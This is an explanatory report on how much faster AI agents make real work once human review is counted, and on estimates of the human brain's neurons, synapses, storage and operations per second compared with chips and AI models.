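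METR tried to include less tidy tasks in its newest work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that need judgement. In one of them, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, so there is no speed ratio to report for them.

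### When checking becomes the slow part

If agents write code several times as fast as people, a company that adopts them might expect several times as much software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the program. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

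Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The increase also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times.

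The size of the effect is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI, and two alternative methods gave gains of only about 1.14 and 1.18 times, the larger of which was not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company was also an unusually favourable place to try AI, since it did not limit how much anyone could use. However, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the extra pull requests were not just old work cut into smaller pieces.

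By the end, AI tools had written about 90% of the pull requests, so the modest gain cannot be due to developers ignoring them. Much of a developer's job is deciding what to build, explaining it and checking the result, and agents do not speed up those parts to the same extent. Review shows this most clearly:

| | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
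| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests with a written human comment therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21 / 39), close to the growth in the number of reviewers, so people did not get much faster at careful review. The company kept its output growing by approving more changes without comment and using AI to check AI's work.

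This may have done little harm. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed about the same, and they did not follow AI-written changes with more bug fixes than usual. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that such measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be easy to maintain. If the company had kept its old standard of human review, with the same load per reviewer, its total output could have grown by only about 1.5 times.

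The pattern is less consistent in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together close without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers more than 2,000 code repositories, finds that about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI get a human review. The rate for AI-written ones is typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people more than AI code in general.

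Checking an AI tool's work can take more time than the tool saves. In the office study by Wang and colleagues, freelancers who handed a whole task to AI were 17.7% slower than those who used none, largely because they had to verify and debug the result. Those who used AI for a single step were 24.3% faster. The slowdown figure is based on roughly three people, since about a quarter of the 48 freelancers used AI and a quarter of those handed over the whole task. A field study cited by He and colleagues provides stronger evidence. It found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI, though it used older tools.

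### Time per correct result

A fairer comparison counts failures and checking as well as the agent's running time. Suppose a person can do a task correctly in *H* minutes. An agent takes *a* minutes per attempt, someone needs *c* minutes to check each attempt, and a share *p* of attempts are correct. If attempts succeed or fail independently, it takes 1/*p* of them on average to get a correct one, so

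expected time per correct result = (*a* + *c*) / *p*

Take a three-hour task, so *H* = 180. At 8.5 times human speed, the agent needs about 21 minutes per attempt. Let it succeed 46% of the time, OpenAI's October estimate for tasks of two to four hours, and let each check take 30 minutes. The expected time is

(21 + 30) / 0.46 ≈ 111 minutes

The agent is now only 1.6 times as fast as the person. Without checking, the time would be 46 minutes, but nobody would know which attempts were correct. These numbers come from different tasks and agents, and the checking time is assumed, so the example shows how the terms combine but does not predict the gain in any particular office.

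The result depends heavily on the success rate. At the March estimate of 23%, the same calculation gives 222 minutes, which is slower than doing the work by hand. By October the success rate had doubled, so an agent would have saved time even if it ran no faster than in March.

Handing over the task saves time only if *a* + *c* is less than *pH*. At the October success rate, *pH* is about 83 minutes, so the check has to take less than about 62 minutes. Many checks are quick, such as running a set of tests, but others are almost as much work as the task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can still need substantial human correction.

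The assumption that attempts are independent is too generous to the agent. METR found that on tasks of about 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying does not help with a task on which the agent always fails. A more realistic plan is to let the agent try once and have a person do the task if the check fails. The expected time is then

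*a* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × *H* = 21 + 30 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 148 minutes

or about 1.2 times as fast as the person working alone. This plan breaks even at exactly the same checking time as repeated attempts, because both save time only when *a* + *c* is less than *pH*.

The calculation favors the person in two ways. It assumes that the person never makes a mistake and needs no reviewer, which is untrue of most people. It also adds the agent's minutes to the person's, although the person can do something else while the agent runs. Retrying takes 30 / 0.46 ≈ 65 minutes of human attention per correct result, instead of 180. The agent therefore looks considerably better to an employer who cares more about staff time than about when the result arrives.

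### Running many copies

A company can also run many agents at once. Five copies working on the three-hour task would all finish after about 21 minutes, and if their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one was correct would be 1 − 0.54⁵, or about 95%. A person would still have to check the attempts one after another until one passed, which would take about 62 minutes on average, so the whole process would take about 83 minutes instead of 111. More copies would hardly shorten this, because each attempt would still take 21 minutes and a person would still have to check about two of them.

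Copies help most where a machine can do the checking, as with code that has to pass tests or a proof that a program can verify. Even then, they raise throughput without shortening a single attempt. METR makes the same distinction when it defines a task, treating 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times because many people or agents could share the problems. A thousand copies could finish them all in the time one copy needs for one problem. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, which copies could not divide up in the same way because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to somebody who knows what has already been tried.

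## How complex the brain is beside a chip or an AI model

The brain makes up for slow neurons by using a very large number of them at once. The usual estimates are 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, both extrapolated from small samples. The synapse estimate is much less certain.

### Counting neurons

For years textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. Goriely (2024) notes in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that no clear study supports that number. Earlier estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981.

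The obvious method is to count the cells in a few thin slices and multiply by the volume, but this works only where the tissue is uniform, which the brain as a whole is not. Herculano-Houzel and Lent (2005), in *Isotropic Fractionator*, solved the problem by making the brain uniform. They ground it up. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* describes the steps. A researcher hardens the tissue with a fixative and grinds it in detergent, which dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. A dye makes every nucleus visible, and the researcher counts the nuclei in a few tiny samples of the liquid. An antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of neurons, then shows what share of them belong to neurons:

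neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × share with NeuN

If a brain yielded a litre of liquid with 170 million nuclei per millilitre, and half of those nuclei contained NeuN, the brain had 85 billion neurons. The method assumes that no cells get lost and that each has exactly one nucleus. It also misses the types of neuron that don't make NeuN.

The figure of 86 billion comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains, with an average of 86.1 billion and a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely's complaint is that four brains can't support such a precise number. With so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average is

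86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1 / √4 ≈ 86 ± 13 billion

or 73 to 99 billion. A second study used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but scaling for weight would only raise their average to about 79 billion, and within that group the heavier brains did not have more neurons. Goriely finds no good explanation for the gap.

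Roberto Lent, whose group did the second study, replied with *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). He stresses how hard it is to obtain and process human brains after death, though he too recommends using the number with caution. Goriely seems right about the statistics, because nine brains with a combined average of about 76 billion don't establish 86 billion for people in general. The dispute hardly matters for a comparison with computers, since the highest estimate in the disputed range is only 1.6 times the lowest.

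Where the neurons are matters more. According to the Harvard database BioNumbers, 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that is best known for coordinating movement and makes up only a tenth of the brain's mass. Most of these are tiny cells with a handful of inputs each. The cortex, which does most of what people mean by thinking, has about 16 billion neurons, but that figure is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, and in each study some people had about twice as many as others.

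### Counting synapses

Synapses are too small for an ordinary light microscope to pick out reliably in dense tissue, so researchers cut a sample into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace the cells from slice to slice. The main reference points are two samples of about a cubic millimetre each, one human and one mouse. The human sample, called H01, is a piece of cortex surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues cut it into 5,019 slices for *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024). The tissue looked normal under a light microscope, but they could not rule out subtle effects of the disease or its treatment. The MICrONS Consortium described the mouse sample in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple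 areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), and also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos.

| | H01 (human) | MICrONS (mouse) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volume | 1.05 mm³ | about 0.93 mm³ |
| Cells | 57,180 | more than 200,000 |
| Neurons | 16,087 | 84,035 separated in the larger of two parts |
| Synapses the software found | 150 million | 524 million |
| Synapses the software missed | 11% of excitatory, 35% of inhibitory | about 11% |
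| False detections | about 3% | about 4% |
| Synapses per neuron | about 9,500 | about 4,000 |

Allowing for both kinds of error, Shapson-Coe and colleagues estimate that H01 contains 153 million synapses. Scaling this up by volume to the whole cortex, which has roughly 500,000 cubic millimetres of grey matter, gives 7 × 10¹³ synapses. Scaling by neuron count, with 9,500 synapses for each of 16 billion neurons, gives 1.5 × 10¹⁴. The second figure is about twice the first because H01 has few neurons for its size, about 16,000 per cubic millimetre, while *Of mice and men* puts human temporal cortex at about 25,700.

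Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) gives the common figure for the whole brain, roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses. Other estimates go up to 10¹⁵. Multiplying 9,500 synapses per neuron by all 86 billion neurons gives 8 × 10¹⁴, but that treats the small cells of the cerebellum as if they were cortical neurons. The total can also be inflated by double counting, since each synapse joins two neurons. *On human nanoscale synaptome* therefore halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron, which is correct only if the per-neuron figure includes both inputs and outputs rather than inputs alone. The lower end of the range, 10¹⁴ to a few times that, looks better supported, but the comparisons below use the full range because forecasters do.

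These projects have reliably counted the synapses in a cubic millimetre of brain, but they have traced far fewer of them and are still a long way from a reliable wiring diagram. By late 2024, people had checked and corrected the axons of only 1,433 neurons in the mouse sample, some only partly. According to the MICrONS Consortium, an axon takes 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. At that rate, one axon takes between a day and two and a half weeks.

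The two samples also show that synapse density is a poor measure of ability. The mouse tissue has nearly four times as many synapses per cubic millimetre as the human tissue, but human cortex has more synapses per neuron and more branches on each dendrite, and it is far larger.

### Inside one neuron

A unit in an artificial neural network usually multiplies each input by a parameter, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the total. Dendrites can do more. Luo explains in Nautilus that they can respond specifically to inputs that arrive almost together, and that some amplify signals beyond what simple addition would give.

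David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure the difference in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They fed random spikes to an existing computer model of one large neuron from the rat cortex, with 1,278 simulated synapses. They then trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the model neuron would fire. Accurate prediction required networks with five to eight layers. One that did well had seven layers of 128 units each, or about 900 in total. Much of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which passes current only if the membrane around it is already excited. When they removed NMDA receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

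The networks in the experiment imitated a computer model of a large neuron with elaborate dendrites, so the result doesn't justify multiplying the brain's 86 billion neurons by 900 to get an equivalent number of artificial ones. A living cell may be more complicated than the model or, on the inputs it normally receives, simpler. Most of the brain's neurons are also much smaller cells, found in the cerebellum.

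The size of the network also depends on its design. In *The ELM Neuron* (2023), Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same neuron model with fewer than 10,000 parameters, where the earlier network had millions. They did it by building in slowly fading memory, which real neurons have and the earlier network had to approximate. A part can also be hard to imitate even if its job is simple. Engineers' models of a single transistor can have hundreds of parameters because its physics is complicated, yet in a digital chip the transistor only switches on and off.

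The study does show that at least one common kind of neuron does more than compute a weighted sum and apply a threshold. Researchers don't yet know whether the extra detail matters for intelligence, or what else a measure of the brain's complexity should include. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists several candidates that a count of neurons and synapses leaves out, including direct electrical junctions between neurons, chemicals that alter whole circuits, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. Glia outnumber neurons two to one in the H01 sample of human cortex, so if they also compute, the usual counts are too low.

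### How much a synapse stores

In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues found a way to estimate how finely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. Sometimes one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have received the same spikes, so if the brain set strengths perfectly they should be equally strong. The researchers measured such pairs in rat hippocampus, using size as a stand-in for strength, and found that the two were nearly the same size. Across the whole sample, however, the largest synapses were about 60 times the size of the smallest. That range has room for about 26 sizes that remain distinguishable despite the small mismatches, so

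bits per synapse = log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7

In 2024, Mohammad Samavat and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, used a different calculation on more data and got 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

These are measurements of size in dead tissue, and a downstream neuron may not respond differently to all 26 levels, especially because synapses release neurotransmitter somewhat at random. Some earlier experiments suggested that individual synapses switch between two strengths, in which case each would store 1 bit. The total would then range from about 12 terabytes, for 10¹⁴ synapses at 1 bit each, to about 590 terabytes, for 10¹⁵ synapses at 4.7 bits each. Von Neumann's estimate was about 60,000 times the top of that range.

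A model parameter stores roughly as much information as a synapse. DeepSeek-V3.2 stores each parameter in 8 bits, and operators often compress models to 4 bits per parameter with little loss. John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which can only be memorised, and found that the models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. Any large difference in capacity between a brain and a model therefore has to come from the number of synapses or parameters.

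### What to pair with what

Transistor and parameter counts are exact where manufacturers and developers publish them. Nvidia's B200 package has 208 billion transistors, and its successor, Rubin, has 336 billion. The WSE-3, a wafer-scale chip from the American company Cerebras, has 4 trillion. Among AI models, DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 1 trillion. Several leading developers don't disclose their models' parameter counts. Mordecki gives a range of 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters for the largest models but cites no source. The range fits the published counts, but some undisclosed models may be larger.

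| Pairing | In the brain | In the machine | Which has more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron with transistor | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2 to 3 × 10¹¹ (package), 4 × 10¹² (wafer-scale chip) | machine, by 2 to 50 times |
| Synapse with transistor | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 2 to 3 × 10¹¹ (package), 4 × 10¹² (wafer-scale chip) | brain, by 300 to 5,000 times (package) or 25 to 250 times (wafer-scale chip) |
| Synapse with parameter | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.7 to 1 × 10¹² | brain, by 100 to 1,500 times |

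Equating one neuron with one transistor is the comparison most favorable to the machine and the least justified. A neuron has thousands of connections, compared with a transistor's three, and its synapses store a record of past activity, which a transistor in a logic gate does not.

Synapses and transistors are closer in scale, but a synapse still does more. A processor's fast memory normally uses six transistors to hold one bit, so holding the 4.7 bits attributed to a synapse takes about 28, before adding any circuitry to multiply the stored value by a signal. On that basis, the brain has the equivalent of thousands of times as many transistors as a chip package, or more. But the package also contains memory dies, which most transistor counts leave out. Those in the B200 hold about 190 gigabytes, or 1.5 × 10¹² bits. Each bit has its own transistor, so the memory dies have about seven times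 as many transistors as the processor.

The third pairing is the most sensible, since synapses and parameters both set the strength of a connection and change with learning. But one parameter can do the work of many synapses. A language model applies the same parameters to every word of a text. Many image-recognition programs likewise apply one small set of parameters across the whole picture, whereas the visual cortex needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. The brain also sometimes uses many synapses for a single connection. In H01, 96.5% of the connections that the software traced onto a cell consisted of one synapse, but one pair of neurons shared 53, which a modeller would probably represent with a single larger parameter. Many synapses also help control breathing, balance and digestion, which language models don't do.

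Other differences favour the synapse. Its strength can change within a fraction of a second depending on what it has just transmitted, and it keeps learning throughout life, while most models' parameters stay fixed once training ends. It isn't clear which set of differences matters more. Models with a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses already answer factual questions on more subjects than any one person could, so a model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily know less. Models also learn from much more text, about 10¹³ words or pieces of words by Mordecki's figures, while a person meets 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood.

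### Three meanings of "complex"

People who call the brain the most complex object in the known universe rarely say how they measure complexity. Often they just count parts, as in the table above, and by that measure a large enough heap of sand would be more complex than a brain.

Mathematicians have a stricter definition, named after Andrey Kolmogorov, in which an object's complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits because it has no pattern that would shorten the program. A blank memory chip has billions of parts but low complexity because it repeats one tiny circuit.

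The problem with this definition is that pure disorder scores highest. The soup that Herculano-Houzel and Lent made does nothing, yet it has as many nuclei as the brain had, and a list of its molecules' exact positions would be at least as long as one for the intact brain.

The third meaning is variety of function, which covers how many kinds of parts there are and how many different jobs they do. Chip designers build most of a processor's logic from a library of standard gates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand designs, using only a few types of transistor. The brain has far more variety in its basic parts. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted human brain cells by which genes they use and found more than 3,000 groups. The number depends on how finely the cells are sorted, and there is no agreed unit for this kind of complexity. The list of cell types is also incomplete.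 Shapson-Coe and colleagues found 876 triangular neurons in the deep layers of H01, about a third of the spiny neurons there, and showed that most of them point in one of two mirror-image directions, a pattern no one had recognised before and whose function they do not know.

### The genome argument

Kurzweil used the second meaning to argue that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so

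3.1 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits per letter = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

Much of the human genome is repetitive. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to between 30 and 100 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. If he is right, the instructions for building a brain are smaller than many computer programs. The compressed source code of Linux, a widely used operating system, takes up well over 100 megabytes.

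The human genome is far too small to list the target of every synapse in the brain. Picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than half a million times what the genome holds. The genome must therefore contain general rules that cells apply repeatedly, such as which kinds of cell to connect to and when to stop growing.

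The usual reply is that an adult brain contains much more than its genome. In Kolmogorov's terms, and ignoring small corrections,

adult brain ≤ genome + experience + chance + the machinery that reads the genome

with every term in bits. How much experience adds depends on what one counts. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, somebody awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 6 × 10⁹ bits in 30 years, almost exactly the size of the genome. On the estimate that the retina sends 10⁷ bits per second, the same 30 years bring in about 6 × 10¹⁵, which is more than all the synapses could store even on the highest estimate above. The amount that leaves a lasting trace must lie somewhere in between, and the range is too wide for the reply to settle much by itself.

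Chance adds some complexity to the brain. Even nematode worms with identical genes grow up with somewhat different wiring. But random differences make a full description of the brain longer just as grinding up the brain would, and there's little reason to think an engineer would need to copy them.

A more serious problem for Kurzweil is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The genome runs on a living egg cell, with its thousands of kinds of protein, inside a mother's body. The biologist PZ Myers made a version of this objection in 2010, arguing that a genome is no use as a description of the brain to anyone who can't work out how its proteins fold and interact. Biologists have had a nearly complete human genome since 2003, and they still can't derive a brain circuit from it.

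So the argument gives a reasonable limit on how much design there is in a brain, at least if you already have a cell to run it in. It doesn't limit how much an adult has learned or show how long the design will take to understand. AI models have a similar split between design and learned content. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program that trains small language models, has about 600 lines of code in its two main files. DeepSeek-V3.2's trained parameters take up 671 gigabytes, and most of what is in them came from the training data.

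### Where computers are still behind

A single package has fewer transistors than the brain has synapses, but many packages can be used together. A data centre with 100,000 B200s has 2 × 10¹⁶ transistors in the processors alone, which is 20 to 200 times the number of synapses in a brain. No published AI model comes close to 10¹⁴ parameters, largely because of cost. Developers could build a larger model if they expected it to be worth training.

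The brain's estimated 12 to 590 terabytes would fit on one to twenty large hard disks, but disks are far too slow for a model that has to read its parameters for every token. Holding the same data in fast attached memory would take about 65 to 3,100 B200 packages, whereas the brain stores all of it where the signals pass.

Computers have far fewer connections per part and less variety of parts than the brain, and more hardware of the same kind won't change that. A logic gate usually feeds only a few others, while a cortical neuron feeds thousands. Engineers have had little reason to close the gap, because uniform parts with few connections are easier to design, test and manufacture, and software can supply much of the missing variety. Doing this in software takes extra operations, because a machine needs many simple steps to imitate what a synapse or dendrite does in one.

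## Estimates of the brain's operations per second

Researchers estimate the brain's operations per second by working out how many a computer would need to do the brain's job. They can't measure the figure directly, because neurons don't add or multiply numbers. Published estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³, mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's biology the computer has to reproduce.

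Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed these answers for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Joseph Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, and he consulted more than 30 experts, many of them neuroscientists. He distinguishes four methods:

- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, and scales up the program's cost to the whole brain.
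- The mechanistic method counts the signals in the brain and asks how many operations it takes to model each one.
- The limit method works out the most operations that the brain's energy supply could support.
- The communication method starts from the amount of traffic between neurons.

### Moravec's retina calculation

The best-known functional estimate comes from Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*. He chose the retina because biologists understand it unusually well and because robots need programs that do a similar job. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports on one patch of the image, signalling a difference in brightness across space or over time. Moravec treated this as a million edge and motion detections, repeated about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for one detection, so the retina's work comes to

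10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. The whole brain then needs

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

or 100 million MIPS. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, converts this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using a rough relationship between the two units in real computers (millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89).

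The factor of 100,000 that Moravec used to scale from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step in his estimate. He based it on volume, but he also gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would have given 10¹² instructions per second.

Even the volume ratio looks too high. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. But the retina lines roughly 70% of the inside of an eyeball about 2.2 centimetres across, so its area is

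0.7 × π × 2.2² ≈ 11 square centimetres

A retina half a millimetre thick has a volume of about 0.55 cubic centimetres, and the brain is about 2,700 times as large. Scaling by volume therefore gives 2.7 × 10¹² instructions per second for the brain. Scaling by synapses would probably raise the factor again, because most of the retina's neurons are light-sensitive cells with few inputs. There is no obvious reason to prefer one of these measures, and the choice changes the result by a factor of about 100.

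The 1,000 MIPS for the retina itself may also be too low, since it covers only edges and motion. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict when the retina's output cells will fire, and Carlsmith estimates that such networks need roughly 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell or more. At that rate, a million cells would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 10,000 times Moravec's figure, although a program could share much of the work between neighbouring cells. But much simpler models do nearly as well. In a 2016 talk, Markus Meister described one that filters the image and applies a simple rule to the result. Its predictions had a correlation of about 80% with a cell's responses to a film of natural scenes. The cell's responses to repeated showings had a correlation of only 85 to 90% with each other, so a bigger model could do only a little better.

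*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) uses chess to check its estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but nobody has measured that efficiency. If the retina calculation had given 10¹⁶ instructions per second, Kasparov's efficiency would have been about 1 in 3,000, which seems no less plausible because the brain did not evolve to play chess.

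His other check compares the brain's memory with its speed. At one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses hold 100 million megabytes. Computers in his day had about one megabyte per MIPS, so the brain's memory seemed to match its speed. That ratio reflected what customers chose to buy, and it has not lasted. Nvidia's B200 has roughly 1/20,000 of the memory that the ratio would require for its speed.

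Carlsmith lists several other functional estimates. Kurzweil scaled up a model of how the brain locates sounds and got 10¹⁴ calculations per second. He also used a simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum that needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron, which gives 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. Eric Drexler, an engineer, compared AI programs for vision, speech and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. The functional estimates Carlsmith lists range from 10¹² to 10¹⁵. He gives them less weight than synapse counts, because it is hard to say how much of a region's job a program does and whether the rest of the brain resembles that region.

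### Counting spikes at synapses

The usual mechanistic estimate multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate, which Carlsmith takes to be 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, mainly on the evidence of the brain's energy budget:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving per second

In the simplest model, each spike that reaches a synapse takes one operation, in which the program adds that synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The program doesn't have to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Eight-bit numbers are probably precise enough, because estimates of what a synapse stores are around 5 bits or lower.

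This leaves out some of what happens at a real synapse. Its effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP per spike to model that. Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 FLOP, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave a margin for anything else that matters. So

(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

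Many people have done a version of this calculation, with answers from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and one spike per second, and got 10¹⁵. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses each, 100 spikes per second and 5 bits per spike. That comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the firing rate, and the brain's energy supply could not support an average of 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith warns against being reassured by how close many of these estimates are, because they share a method and would all be wrong if that method were wrong.

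The method counts no operations for a synapse that is waiting for a spike. Many simulation programs instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond, that takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes. Carlsmith regards the extra updates as an engineering problem, because nothing changes at a waiting synapse in the simple model. If synapses do something important between spikes, his range is too low.

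### What it costs to decide when a neuron fires

The brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, so it might seem safe to ignore the neurons. But a program may have to work out every millisecond whether each neuron fires, while an average synapse receives at most about one spike per second. The two costs can therefore be similar. Carlsmith compares several ways of modelling the decision, each applied to 10¹¹ neurons:

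| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | Whole brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The simple rule that units in many AI models use | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Two equations that reproduce most known firing patterns (Izhikevich) | 13 | 1 millisecond | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Equations for the currents through the cell's membrane (Hodgkin and Huxley) | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
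| The network that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained to imitate a detailed model | 10⁷ | 1 millisecond | 10²¹ FLOP/s |
| The detailed model itself | 10¹⁰ (very rough) | 1 millisecond | 10²⁴ FLOP/s |

Carlsmith uses the first three rows as his range. He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations include more detail than a computer would need to do what the brain does. His main reasons are that simpler models predict the behavior of real neurons fairly well in existing experiments, and that AI models do complex tasks with very simple units. Most of the experiments, however, used cells in a dish, often with current injected straight into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites. The success of AI models shows that simple units can be useful, but it doesn't show that neurons are simple.

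The network of Beniaguev, Segev and London is the main evidence for a much higher figure, and it has become weaker since Carlsmith wrote. He suggested that a smaller network might do the same job, and the ELM neuron of Spieler and colleagues later did it with fewer than 10,000 parameters. If the program uses each parameter once per millisecond, at two operations each, the cost is

10⁴ × 2 × 1,000 steps per second × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

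This is about a thousandth of the computation the original network needs. It is still an overestimate for a real brain, because it treats even the tiny cells of the cerebellum as large cortical neurons.

A more general argument that dendrites add little comes from Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time and now runs Anthropic. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, that each addition costs 1 FLOP, and that applying a rule to a total costs 10. A neuron without dendrites then costs 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP. Now give it ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own rule before passing the result to the cell body:

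10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

Simulating a dendrite's branches adds only 11% to the number of operations. Because a dendrite is a tree, it can't have more branches than inputs, and even with one branch per input, the total rises by a factor of about 11. This assumes, however, that the program processes every input at every step. If it processes only spikes, which are rare, but still has to update the branches every millisecond, a hundred branches could increase the number of operations a hundredfold.

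### Learning and other signals

A computer that matches the brain also has to learn. Simple versions of Hebb's rule take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP each time a synapse changes. Gradient descent, which trains most AI models by adjusting each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. On this evidence, Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which is within his existing range for synapses. He calls learning one of his largest uncertainties, since nobody knows how the brain does it. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might also tune its ion channels, the tiny pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. Neurons have many more ion channels than synapses, so that would raise the estimate.

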